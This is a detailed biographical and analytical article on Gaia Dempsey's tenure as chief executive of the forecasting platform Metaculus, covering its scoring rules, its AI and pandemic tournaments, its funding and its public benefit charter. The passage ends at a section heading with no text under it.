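# Gaia Dempsey's tenure as chief executive of Metaculus

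## Metaculus and Gaia Dempsey up to her appointment in 2020

Gaia Dempsey is a technology entrepreneur who was chief executive of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, from June 2020 until April 2024, when the company announced Deger Turan as her successor. Metaculus publishes questions about future events, collects probabilities from thousands of users, and combines them into a public forecast for each question. Once the outcome is known, it scores everyone who took part.

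Before joining Metaculus, Dempsey co-founded DAQRI, a Los Angeles company that made augmented-reality headsets, which overlay digital images on the wearer's view. In 2022 she turned Metaculus into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to stated public benefits. She also announced a new team for forecasting AI (Dempsey, 2022).

### How the platform works

A Metaculus question needs an answer that strangers could agree on afterwards. Its author writes resolution criteria, which state in advance what counts as a "yes" or, if the answer is a number, which published figure will determine it. Moderators edit the draft before the question opens. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract. If reports of the outcome conflict too badly, an administrator marks the question "ambiguous" and nobody gets a score.

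Most questions are either binary or continuous. A binary question resolves yes or no, and users answer it with a probability. An example is "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" A continuous question asks for a number or a date. The user draws a curve over the possible answers by combining up to five bell-shaped components, and the area under the curve across any range is the probability that the answer falls in that range. Users can revise a forecast until the question closes.

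Metaculus asks its users for probabilities, so it needs a way to combine them into one forecast. In a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome, the price serves as the forecast.

During Dempsey's tenure, Metaculus had two ways of combining users' forecasts. One, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If three people have equally recent forecasts of 20%, 60% and 80%, the Community Prediction is 60%. It stays at 60% if the lowest forecast drops to 1%, whereas a plain average would fall from 53% to 47%. Using the median limits the effect of a single extreme forecast, and the weighting keeps old forecasts from delaying the response to news. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor later ones.

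The company launched the Metaculus Prediction in June 2017. According to Metaculus staff, its statistical model gives more weight to users with better records and then "extremises" the result, pushing it further from 50% to correct for systematic biases in human judgment.

Comparing the two requires a score, such as the Brier score. For a binary question, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

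Because the error is squared, users get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A user who believes 70% and says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same user says 90%, the expected score worsens to 0.25, the same as for answering 50%. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Many rules that seem reasonable lack it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that scores users by the probability they put on the right answer, so that higher scores are better. Asked whether a fair die will show a six, a user who says 5% scores 0.80 on average under that rule, while one who gives the true figure of about 17% scores only 0.72.

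By Metaculus's figures, the Metaculus Prediction, an elaborate model, had a Brier score of 0.107 on questions that resolved in 2021. This was slightly better than the 0.108 for the Community Prediction, a simple median. A forecaster who put 67% on the right answer every time would get about the same score. Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, after Dempsey's tenure.

Continuous questions need other measures. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to a whole curve by adding up the squared errors on "will the answer fall below this?" for every possible threshold, so lower is again better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the curve's height at the actual answer. Higher is better, and a flat curve over the whole range scores 0.

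A user who spreads their forecast evenly over the correct half of the range gets a log score of about 0.7. Choosing the wrong half would in theory bring an infinite penalty, but Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to every curve, which limits the score to about −4.6. The asymmetry is deliberate and also applies to binary questions, where moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a user 0.009 when right and loses them 2.3 when wrong.

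Individual users saw none of these numbers as their main score. Until Metaculus changed the system in November 2023, they competed for Metaculus points, which mixed two components. One rewarded a forecast for beating a 50% guess. The other worked like a bet against every other forecaster on the question. The Metaculus formula for the first component, at any moment, is

(45 + 15 log₂(1 + N/30)) × log₂(p/0.5)

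where N is the number of forecasters and p is the probability the user gave to what actually happened. With 30 forecasters the bracket equals 60, so a 70% forecast earns about 29 points if the event happens and loses about 44 if it does not. The betting component has a multiplier of its own, 30 log₂(1 + N/30), which starts from zero and grows faster. At 30 forecasters it is half the size of the first multiplier, and at 210 the two are equal at 90. Popular questions therefore carried more points on both counts, and a larger share of the weight went to the bet against other forecasters.

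Metaculus averaged the points over the whole life of the question and counted the time before a user's first forecast as zero, which rewarded early forecasting. Points also added up across questions, so a high total reflected how much someone forecast as well as how accurately.

### The platform she joined

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, both at the University of California, Santa Cruz, founded Metaculus with Max Wainwright, a data scientist and former postdoc there. They founded it in November 2015, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The name comes from a genus of plant-eating mites.

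Aguirre had also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, and Metaculus grew partly out of its work. In an account on the physics blog Backreaction (2016), Aguirre gave two motives for the site. The first was to forecast how technologies such as AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would develop, which was the institute's central question. The institute could have hired researchers to do this, but Aguirre wanted to try a public platform that would produce accurate forecasts if enough people took part. The second motive was to predict the impact of scientific research. Dempsey's later emphasis on AI thus extended a plan that was in place more than four years before she took charge.

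The early site strongly reflected its founders' day jobs. On December 30, 2015, a member of the American Association of Variable Star Observers wrote about Laughlin's new project in a forum post, AAVSO's *Scientific prediction markets* (2015), and pointed readers to questions about undiscovered planets in the solar system and the naming of planets around other stars. Other early questions asked whether 2016 would be the warmest year on record and whether an AI could pass for human over 20 questions by 2017.

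Some months later the site had about 1,300 registered users, who forecast for points and bragging rights, according to Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind*. In a review of more than 2,000 of their predictions, events they had called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, called calibration, was a good early sign. The evidence was modest, though, because many users answer the same question, so the 2,000 predictions covered far fewer separate events.

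The site had also had its first well-known miss. Users put the chance that the United Kingdom would vote to leave the European Union at 32%, for a poor Brier score of 0.46. Aguirre replied that the aim is to produce a probability, not a yes or no. That defense is fair but limited. Events with a 32% chance happen about one time in three, so only a long record of forecasts is enough to judge whether the platform is any good.

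Metaculus was late to introduce cash prizes, and they were small. The Bentham Prize, introduced in January 2020, paid $300, $200 and $100 every two weeks for the most valuable contributions by users. In February Metaculus added a prize series for forecasts and analysis of the COVID-19 outbreak, named after Li Wenliang, the doctor in Wuhan who had warned colleagues about the virus. That spring, the outside forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020) wrote in *Forecasting Newsletter* that Metaculus had "an active community and lots of interesting questions".

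### DAQRI and 7th Future

Dempsey worked in hardware before she moved to forecasting. DAQRI started in 2010 with augmented reality for smartphones, and an early product, made with Crayola, turned colouring-book pages into 3D objects on the screen. Consumers showed little interest. In 2014, according to Protocol, a Kickstarter campaign for interactive blocks drew fewer than 200 backers, and the company turned to industrial customers.

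DAQRI's best-known product was the Smart Helmet, a $15,000 hard hat with a see-through display, cameras and a thermal sensor. Dempsey spent much of her time at the company explaining it. Silicon Republic reported that at the Inspirefest conference in 2015 she used the example of a technician at the top of a wind turbine who needs repair instructions but has no free hand to hold them. As vice president of marketing, she said in a promotional video quoted in Archinect's *This augmented reality helmet could revolutionize the construction site*, "We really feel we have a shot to be the next industrial revolution."

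She held several other posts at DAQRI. Construction Management's *Daqri's AR smart helmet will be industry's 'interface to the Internet'* described her as international managing director around the time the company opened a European headquarters in Dublin. The Org, a site that publishes career profiles, also lists her as vice president of DAQRI Labs. By the time DAQRI began shipping its lighter, cheaper Smart Glasses, priced at $4,995, she was vice president of business operations. She told the Los Angeles Business Journal that the glasses suited inspection and design review, where workers often don't need a hard hat.

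DAQRI did not last, though it had grown to about 400 employees in six offices and raised roughly $300 million, most of it from the private equity firm Tarsadia. More than ten former employees, all speaking anonymously, told Protocol that the company's helmet was never ready for wide use and struggled to get the safety certifications it needed. They blamed heavy spending, a lack of direction, poor leadership and an owner who left the executives little power. Protocol's account does not mention Dempsey and names two other people as DAQRI's successive chief executives.

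DAQRI began laying off staff in 2017. On September 13, 2019, Engadget reported in *Another AR headset startup closes its doors* that the company had shut its headquarters and planned to sell its assets. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, later took on some of the assets and about two dozen employees.

Dempsey had meanwhile founded 7th Future, a research consultancy that, according to The Org, works with technology leaders on the ethical use of emerging technologies. She was also already involved with Metaculus. According to the podcast Global Guessing, which later interviewed her, she joined Metaculus in 2019 after its founders recruited her. The podcast's hosts also say she sees a connection between augmented reality and forecasting because both extend human abilities.

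### The pandemic article and the appointment

On May 13, 2020, Dempsey, Aguirre and Laughlin argued for crowd forecasting in *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis*, an opinion article in Scientific American. When a warning helps prevent a disaster, they argued, people conclude that there was never much to worry about. They thought this had happened with the Y2K computer bug and the hole in the ozone layer. To decide whether to intervene, they argued, a government needs to forecast what would happen both with and without the intervention.

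The three argued that such pictures have to come as ranges of probability, because a flat yes or no is rarely useful. This criticism doesn't apply to binary questions like those on Metaculus, since users answer them with a probability. A health ministry that knows the chance of a major pandemic in any given year can decide how much to spend on preparing for one, which it cannot do with a pundit's "yes".

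The article's example was a forecast of total COVID-19 infections worldwide. The median was 622 million, with a 25% chance of fewer than 210 million and a 25% chance of more than 1.6 billion. The crowd therefore gave a 50% chance to a range whose upper end was almost eight times its lower end. The article makes its point most persuasively here, because a planner who saw only the median would have missed how little anybody knew in the spring of 2020. The example is weaker as a forecast to be scored later, because the article gave neither an end date nor a rule for counting undetected infections.

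They also argued that forecasts should draw on a wide range of people, giving more weight to those with expertise or a strong record, and that forecasting is a skill people can improve with feedback. Two of them had founded Metaculus and the third was its consultant, a stake they disclosed. They pointed readers to forecasting efforts at Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon and to Good Judgment Open, a rival platform. Metaculus, they wrote, had gathered more than 18,000 predictions about the pandemic since late January. They called its track record "remarkably good" but cited no scores.

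Aguirre announced Dempsey's appointment in an undated notice on Metaculus. The best evidence for the month is her profile on The Org, which lists her as chief executive from June 2020. This fits the byline in Scientific American, which in mid-May still described her as the founder of 7th Future and a consultant to Metaculus. Aguirre also wrote that she had been part of the team for more than a year, which is consistent with her joining in 2019. The notice may have gone up somewhat after she took over.

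Aguirre wrote that in that year she had gone from adviser to "prime mover on the pandemic project". He expected the company to move faster and in new directions under her. He stayed on as board president and told users that he and the other founders would "continue to be centrally involved".

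## 2020 to 2021: the AI progress tournament and pandemic forecasting

In December 2020, six months after Dempsey took over, Metaculus opened a tournament called Forecasting AI Progress, with $50,000 in prizes. The project began before her tenure. In July 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 contract with Metaculus for work on forecasting machine learning, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2019). Metaculus also ran a smaller series of AI questions on a separate part of its site in late 2019 and early 2020. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Javier Prieto (2023) describes the respondents as a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts.

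It is less clear who designed the tournament. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher interested in the economics of computing, posted the launch announcement on the forum LessWrong. The tournament's page, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), lists six advisers but no designer. Three of the advisers, including Metaculus co-founder Max Wainwright, worked at OpenAI. The page does not mention Dempsey, so she may have only overseen a project that others planned.

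The tournament's stated aim was to collect "a massive dataset" of AI forecasts over a range of time frames. Metaculus planned to use the data to train models that combine forecasts well, and then use those models to map the future of AI.

### Rounds, prizes and rules

In three rounds, forecasters answered similar questions about different dates. The prize money went to the five best forecasters in each round, the five best across all rounds, and the five best essays.

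| Prize | What it covered | Opened | Questions | Total | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | 6 months ahead | December 9, 2020 | 29 | $7,000 | $2,200 |
| Hill Climbing | 12 months ahead | January 13, 2021 | 29 | $9,000 | $3,000 |
| Deep Learning | 24 months ahead | February 13, 2021 | 30 | $7,500 | $2,500 |
| Bayes | All three rounds | | | $20,000 | $7,500 |
| Dreyfus | Essays | | | $6,500 | $2,250 |

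Prizes totaled $43,500 for accuracy and $6,500 for essays. Forecasters had about two months to enter each round and could revise their answers as often as they liked. Metaculus scored the answers with its usual points system.

To win a forecasting prize, entrants had to answer every question in the round, or in all three rounds for the Bayes Prize. Metaculus wanted to measure how accuracy changes as the date being predicted gets further away, which would be hard if people skipped the difficult questions. Few entrants answered every question. The Bayes leaderboard on Metaculus' *Contests* page lists nobody with more than 75 answers. Of the first 100 people listed, 21 answered at least 72 questions and 22 answered one.

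Metaculus told entrants to expect their highest score if they reported what they believed. This was true of points but only roughly true of prize money, which depended on rank. A forecaster in tenth place wins nothing by staying there, and might do better by exaggerating a few forecasts and hoping for luck. Much of that luck should even out over 75 questions. Still, the user PepeS finished first with 2,372 points and Pablo second with 2,337, a gap of about 1.5%, and first place paid $2,500 more on the published scale.

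Each round also required entrants to answer questions that would resolve only after Metaculus had paid the prizes, and so could not affect their ranking. Metaculus promised to keep tracking these forecasts so that users could see how well they did over long periods and the company could train its models on the data. But contestants had no financial reason to think about these questions, and those who cared only about the money could enter anything.

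Metaculus was inconsistent about which questions counted toward scores. In its FAQ for the first round, it excluded questions that resolved after about mid-February 2022, which would have ruled out the 24-month questions. Elsewhere it said the unscored questions usually ran for more than two years. The tournament page gives an end date of May 1, 2023, which fits the longer limit.

### The questions and an early complaint

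The tournament had four kinds of question, and Prieto gives examples of each:

- **Benchmark results:** the best performance on a standard test of machine learning. Some of these tests measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text.
- **Computing power:** how much computation the best graphics processor delivers per dollar.
- **Numbers of papers:** how many papers in a given subfield of machine learning would appear on the preprint server arXiv before a given date.
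- **Economic indicators:** the weight of information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index.

Hypermind, another forecasting company, ran the same questions in parallel. Open Philanthropy recommended a $121,124 contract for this collaboration in March 2021 (Good Ventures, *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*, 2021). Metaculus barred its contestants from answering the questions on both sites.

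Some users complained in the first round's discussion thread that the questions were neither very informative nor very stimulating. The FAQ for that round did not address the complaint directly, but it acknowledged that the unscored long-range questions "might be the most important" for understanding the future of AI.

Prieto's later analysis supports part of the complaint. One computing question was about the combined power of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Prieto pointed out that these machines mostly run numerical simulations and that some of the leading ones had no graphics processors. Another question was about the number of new papers over six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. A forecaster could answer both questions correctly and learn little about AI. Overall, the forecasts were only narrowly better than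 chance.

The organizers had a reason to choose such questions. A contest that pays out within a year or two needs regularly published numbers, and these can rarely settle the most important questions about AI. The Dreyfus Prize, named after the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, partly filled this gap by asking for essays that combined Metaculus's AI forecasts into "a coherent view of the future of AI". People could enter without making any forecasts.

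### Forecasts for Virginia

In its report on the Virginia pandemic tournament, Metaculus thanked Dempsey and two colleagues, Tom Liptay and Juan Cambeiro, for making it possible.

When COVID-19 reached the United States, Virginia's officials turned to modelers at the University of Virginia's Biocomplexity Institute and an expert from the RAND Corporation, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Modeling and Foresight Report* (2023). On April 29, 2021, the department and Metaculus opened the Keep Virginia Safe tournament to add crowd forecasts. Although the prize pool was $2,500, a twentieth of the AI tournament's, 224 people made 14,937 forecasts on 86 questions.

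The department helped write the questions. Its COVID-19 teams first listed their priorities and what they were most unsure about. Metaculus then suggested dozens of questions, the department ranked and edited them, and Metaculus wrote the final versions with resolution criteria. The topics included the course of the epidemic, vaccination, the return to normal life, and differences between groups of Virginians.

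Officials brought the forecasts to planning meetings, shared them with the governor at least once, and used them while deciding how to spend a $250 million budget for testing in schools. The most convincing example concerns hospital staff. As the Omicron variant approached, the department could track hospital beds and the university could model their use, but neither had much information on staffing. Metaculus users forecast the average pay of travel nurses in the state, which an epidemic model would not normally do, and the department drew on this forecast when it decided how much flexibility to give hospitals.

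Metaculus admitted, however, that few questions were directly linked to a policy decision. Officials also found some forecasts hard to explain. For example, users had forecast the month in which cases would peak, while officials wanted to know whether the worst was over. Answering that question meant adding up the probabilities for past months, but old forecasts often spread probability over several past months, only one of which could have been the peak.

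By Metaculus's count, the median of the final forecast was within 10% of the true value on 19 of 30 numerical questions, and within 50% on 27. The Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.15, better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, though only seven had resolved. On the numerical and date questions together, the outcome fell inside the crowd's 50% range 21 times out of 43, almost exactly the expected half. The date forecasts were biased, however, since none of the 13 events came later than the crowd's forecast.

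These are also final forecasts, which users could update until a question closed, so how much warning they gave depends on the closing date. Juan Cambeiro (2021) helped write a question on Virginia's average daily cases on August 1, 2021. The question closed a month before that date, with a crowd forecast of 194. As the Delta variant spread, the actual average reached 1,245, more than six times the forecast.

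The partners ran a second tournament, Keep Virginia Safe II, which opened on January 30, 2023, with $20,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2023). It covered subjects beyond COVID-19, such as flu and the number of birds in Virginia that avian influenza would affect. The department stopped consulting the forecasts in September 2023, although the tournament continued until April 2024 (Metaculus, *Keep Virginia Safe II*, 2023).

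### From crowd forecasts to epidemic models

An epidemic model calculates future infections from assumptions such as how fast a new variant spreads or how quickly immunity fades. Early in an outbreak, modelers have little data on either and often choose the values themselves. The Virginia partners explored using forecasts from Metaculus users instead. For example, users would forecast a variant's growth rate, and the modelers would run the model with that figure. The modelers could also use the forecasts to decide which scenarios to model or which scenario was most likely. In mid-2022 Metaculus still described this work as exploratory, and it reported no test of whether the crowd's values made the models more accurate.

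Another approach is to combine the models' results with human forecasts without changing the models. *Chimeric forecasting*, by McAndrew, Codi and colleagues including Cambeiro and Besiroglu, took this approach in monthly rounds from January to June 2021.

The partners' main evidence that the crowd was worth consulting is *Utility of human judgment ensembles during times of pandemic uncertainty* (Venkatramanan, Cambeiro and colleagues, 2022). Dempsey was one of the ten authors, all of whom worked for the university, Metaculus or the health department. They studied a separate contest, the Real-Time Pandemic Decision Making tournament, in which 129 users made 8,355 predictions on 60 questions. The six rounds ran from November 12, 2021 to March 18, 2022, covering the first Omicron wave in Virginia.

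For case numbers, the comparison was with an ensemble from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which combined dozens of computer models. The researchers measured the error of each median forecast as

|actual cases − forecast cases| / actual cases × 100

and compared the typical error at one, two, three and four weeks ahead. The Metaculus Prediction did about as well as the ensemble throughout, and slightly better at one week. Both underestimated the surge.

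A crowd of 25 to 30 people per question matched dozens of models, which is a good result. But the models' forecasts were public, and the researchers acknowledge that users drew on them. The comparison therefore shows that people could use the available information about as well as the official ensemble did, but not how well they would have forecast without the models.

The tournament's design also limited some forecasts, because each question had a fixed range of possible answers. In the third round, cases rose above the upper limit, but the Metaculus Prediction stayed noticeably below it until the last few days.

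Forecasts of vaccine uptake were more accurate. They were within one percentage point of the true figure at least three weeks ahead, except for first-round forecasts of vaccination among children aged 5 to 11. At longer range, they were generally more accurate than a straight line extended from the last few days of data, though that is a weak baseline. The true figure fell within the crowd's middle 50% range nearly 70% of the time. The researchers count this in the crowd's favor, but a well-calibrated range would have contained only half the outcomes, so the crowd's ranges were too wide.

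The crowd also put the peak of the wave within about a week of the true date, but it settled on mid-January in the first round, before it knew much about Omicron. The researchers think users were simply remembering the previous winter. The crowd missed the next wave. In the sixth round it expected cases to keep falling, and its forecast for the date of the highest count was 84 days off, the largest error the question allowed.

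The paper's strongest evidence for the crowd concerns Omicron's share of infections and its growth rate rather than case counts. On December 20, 2021, the CDC estimated that Omicron had made up 73.2% of US infections in the week of December 12 to 18, with a 95% interval from 34.0% to 94.9%. Many Metaculus users objected that this was implausible given how fast the variant was growing. The CDC later revised the figure to 22.5%, below its original interval. By mid-December, the crowd's estimate of Omicron's growth advantage over Delta had risen to 30%, compared with a later figure of 37%.

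Users also responded quickly to new research. Between December 21 and 23, they raised the probability that Omicron was less deadly than Delta from 67% to 80%, after two preprints found a lower risk of hospitalization. Venkatramanan and colleagues suggest that such an early consensus could have played a pivotal role in public health decisions, but they do not identify a decision that it changed.

### The 2021 infrastructure grant

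Most of Metaculus's tournaments needed outside money, and in 2021 some of it came from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. The fund supports projects useful to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The report *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) lists two grants to Metaculus totaling $308,043, about 18% of the fund's payouts it covers.

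The larger grant, $234,543, went toward salaries. Metaculus was to run about ten tournaments on subjects such as biosecurity, AI, animal welfare and global poverty, and to reduce the work they required from partner organizations. It would also build tools for forecasters and people who use forecasts. The other grant, $73,500, paid for a full-time question writer for a year and included $20,000 for prizes.

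The fund's managers said the money would help Metaculus continue and improve projects like the AI progress tournament and similar contests on animal welfare, alternative proteins and nuclear risk. They gave no figures on how accurate or useful those projects had been, explaining that they were writing shorter reports to save time for grantmaking. They did pay for an annual survey of Metaculus's impact, which would help show how useful its projects were.

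Michael Aird, who evaluated the applications, was working with Metaculus on a tournament at the time. He gathered information and gave the other managers his opinion, but did not vote.

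## 2022: new funding, a public benefit charter and an AI forecasting team

In May 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a $5.5 million grant to Metaculus, about 18 times what the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund had given the company the year before. The month comes from *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022) by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of what Open Philanthropy recommends.

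Metaculus was to use the money to improve its platform and services. Open Philanthropy expected the work to give its own staff, its grantees and many others better tools for planning in areas such as extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens.

Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* (2023) records a second grant, of $3 million, in April 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Platform Development 2024* (2024), which concerns a further $2.75 million, gives the same month for the second grant. Open Philanthropy put more stress on accuracy for the 2023 grant. It wanted more accurate and better calibrated forecasts on subjects such as AI and pandemic preparedness, so that people working on them could make better decisions. It did not in either year cite a score, or a decision that a Metaculus forecast had improved.

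### Grants and paying partners

Metaculus also sold forecasting to organizations. It ran tournaments on partners' topics, and in 2022 it built private spaces where partners could collect forecasts confidentially. Dempsey described this work in her year-in-review letter for 2022 but did not say what partners paid, so it is hard to tell how much the company depended on grants. But she called the $5.5 million "core funding", and it was 71 times the prize money Metaculus offered that year.

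Clients pay for answers to their own questions and may not want anyone else to see them. Grants can fund forecasts that everyone may read but no single customer would buy, and most of the forecasts on the public site were of this kind. But grant funding made Metaculus reliant on one large funder, which also used the forecasts and had clear priorities about their subjects.

On October 14, 2022, *Metaculus Launches the 'Forecasting Our World In Data' Project* (christian and EdMathieu, 2022) announced a tournament supported by the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking body of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund, a smaller donor, failed that autumn. Forecasters would predict thirty measures published by Our World in Data, an online collection of statistics, at 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. The measures included CO2 emissions, supercomputer performance and nuclear stockpiles.

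The tournament rewarded accuracy on the 1-year and 3-year questions and good written analysis on the rest, since forecasters could not wait as long as a century for prize money. This improved on the AI progress tournament, which paid nothing for its long-range forecasts.

Metaculus did not disclose the size of the Future Fund's grant. The $20,000 prize pool is sometimes mistaken for it, but the grant may well have been larger, because the project also used Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus hires for particular projects. The fund had paid more for similar work elsewhere. *ftx grants*, a list of its awards up to July 2022, includes $300,000 for Good Judgment to forecast ten Our World in Data charts or data sets, and $2 million to create the Swift Centre, whose forecasters would work on trends from the same site.

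FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, four weeks after the announcement, and the Future Fund's team resigned the same day. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters' reporting (ABI 2023), some researchers never got promised money, and others tried to repay grants before anyone could order them to. In June 2023 a forum user asked whether Metaculus could still pay the prizes if it had to return the grant. Christian replied that Metaculus would make sure winners got their money, but didn't say whether the grant had arrived.

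Covering $20,000 was manageable for a company that had just received $5.5 million. Losing Open Philanthropy would have been a different matter.

### The public benefit charter

Dempsey announced the change to a public benefit corporation on September 12, 2022, a few months after the first large grant. Metaculus now had three commitments in its charter:

- to help the forecasting community, and researchers who study forecasting, to grow and learn;
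- to inform the decisions of people and organizations that serve the public good;
- to give the public more access to forecasts of public interest.

She presented this as a formal acknowledgement of what the company already did, since it worked largely with nonprofits, foundations, public agencies and academics.

Metaculus remained a for-profit company under the new form. A public benefit corporation has shareholders, can pay them dividends and can raise money by selling shares, unlike a nonprofit, which has no owners and must put any surplus back into its work. The new form changed the directors' duty. Under the law of Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the stated public benefits and the interests of people whom the company affects. A board can therefore turn down a profitable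 project for the sake of the charter, and has some legal cover if investors object.

But enforcement is weak. In Delaware, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over a failure to strike that balance. The law requires a report to shareholders every two years, but by default the public has no right to see it. Dempsey did not say which state's law applied to Metaculus. If its rules were similar to Delaware's, the users who supplied the forecasts could not have enforced the company's charter.

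She promised that the team would report on the commitments annually, which is more than Delaware requires. But the commitments are loose. They don't set a number of free forecasts, a standard of accuracy or a limit on private work. A company that published a few forecasts a year and ran a discussion forum could claim to meet them all.

Dempsey's letter for 2022 is the closest thing to a first report. It covers community events, work for public bodies and forecasts in the press, which roughly correspond to the three commitments. But she mentions the charter only as one of the year's achievements and does not assess the work against each commitment. It is unclear whether Metaculus published a separate report for any later year. The company kept its legal form, and its website still carried the label "Public Benefit Corporation" in July 2026.

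### What Metaculus produced in 2022

By Dempsey's count, Metaculus launched 13 tournaments in 2022 with $77,500 in prizes. A $25,000 biosecurity tournament and the $20,000 Our World in Data tournament would account for more than half of that, leaving an average of about $3,000 for each of the other 11. The AI progress tournament alone had offered $50,000. Most of the new money evidently did not go to prizes, and her letter suggests it went to staff and software.

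Metaculus doubled its staff during the year, though Dempsey did not give the starting or final number. She listed new leadership, AI forecasting, engineering and design teams. Some of the engineers were not due to start until early 2023. The company also rewrote nearly all of its application. It added grouped questions, which show forecasts for several dates on one graph, and revised its scoring system for tournaments.

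In September Metaculus passed a million predictions, on more than 6,000 questions. The total reflects activity more than the number of people who took part, since Philipp Schoenegger, one of the site's Pro Forecasters, had alone made about 6,000 forecasts.

Metaculus set up the Pro Forecaster team after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Dempsey wrote that Metaculus recruited more than 30 people and introduced a review for information hazards, meaning forecasts or reasoning that could do harm if published. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, put the number of recruits at about two dozen. According to FAS's *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*, a Pro needed scores in the top 2% of users, at least a year of experience and a history of explaining forecasts in writing.

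Clients benefited from the written explanations. Schoenegger told FAS that forecasters in public tournaments are torn between helping each other and winning, whereas the professional projects rewarded them for sharing information. He was more careful about accuracy, and did not think anyone yet knew whether his 18-month record showed that he would beat the average forecaster over the next 40 years. This is a fair worry about any team picked from the top of a leaderboard, because some of the people there will have been lucky.

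The war in Ukraine shaped much of the year's work. Metaculus opened a tournament on it within 48 hours of the invasion. Dempsey wrote that the community had accurately predicted the war, but she didn't say what probability it had given or when. Her description would fit a forecast of 60% made a week ahead or one of 95% made a month ahead.

Metaculus also ran Red Lines in Ukraine with the nuclear security expert Peter Scoblic. The project was meant to give early warning if Russia became likely to use nuclear weapons. Pro Forecasters then contributed probabilities and their reasoning to a report on the risk of nuclear escalation. FTX money may have supported this work too, since the Future Fund gave Scoblic $25,000 to write and answer forecasting questions about nuclear war.

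Forecasts like these are very hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.1% chance of nuclear use, another gives 2%, and nothing happens. Their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0004, both close to perfect, although a government should treat the two risks very differently. Telling who was right would take a very large number of such questions. Until then, the forecasters' written reasoning is probably more useful than their scores.

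When clusters of mpox appeared in several countries in May 2022, Metaculus opened questions about the outbreak while data were still scarce. It later published a paper on the exercise in *The Lancet Digital Health* with Tom McAndrew of Lehigh University, who had also worked on its COVID-19 forecasts. Metaculus also continued its work with Virginia's health department.

Metaculus and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, looked for points where policy could reduce nuclear risk between the United States and China. The project focused on the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to their forces. The report combined the views of nuclear and policy specialists with those of Pro Forecasters.

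Metaculus also tried to reach more readers. It placed forecasts in over 800 news articles through Improve the News, a project of the physicist Max Tegmark, who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre. It also published 40 essays containing forecasts that could be proved wrong.

### Dempsey's views on forecasting

Dempsey explained her thinking at greatest length in FAS's *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey*, an interview about a tournament the two organizations were preparing. She compared forecasting to science, where people trust a theory more when it predicts the result of an experiment. She wanted to apply the same test to claims about society and public policy, so that analysts would earn credit for being accurate, whatever their job title.

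She also compared Metaculus to a neural network in which accurate signals reinforce one another and errors cancel out. The comparison depends on her claim that the forecasts are "statistically independent", which is doubtful because Metaculus hides the Community Prediction only at first, and users read each other's comments and the same news. Schoenegger told FAS that he entered all his climate forecasts on the first day so that other people would not sway him.

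The difference matters a lot. If n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)

Averaging 100 independent forecasters (ρ = 0) shrinks the typical error to a tenth of its original size. With a modest correlation of 0.3, the error shrinks only to about 55%, and adding thousands more people would barely help. Metaculus uses a median instead of an average, but a median doesn't remove shared mistakes either. Crowds can still be useful when forecasters share mistakes, though less reliably than the comparison implies.

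The climate tournament was to be Metaculus's first large use of conditional forecasts. Forecasters would estimate, for example, how many drivers would have electric cars if a policy passed and how many if it did not. Dempsey called the difference between the two estimates "the delta" and said the method would make the relative expected value of different policies "unmistakably clear".

That was an overstatement, because a policy's passage can also be evidence about other conditions that affect the outcome. Imagine that voters are equally likely to be keen on electric cars or unenthusiastic. If they are keen, a subsidy has an 80% chance of passing and sales have a 60% chance of reaching a target. If they are unenthusiastic, both chances are 20%. Suppose the subsidy itself has no effect on sales. A perfectly rational forecaster would still put the chance of reaching the target at 52% if the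 subsidy passes and 28% if it fails, a delta of 24 percentage points.

Forecasters can try to allow for this, and careful question writing helps. But a conditional forecast does not by itself measure a policy's effects, so officials would need another argument before acting on it.

### AI as a focus area and the new team

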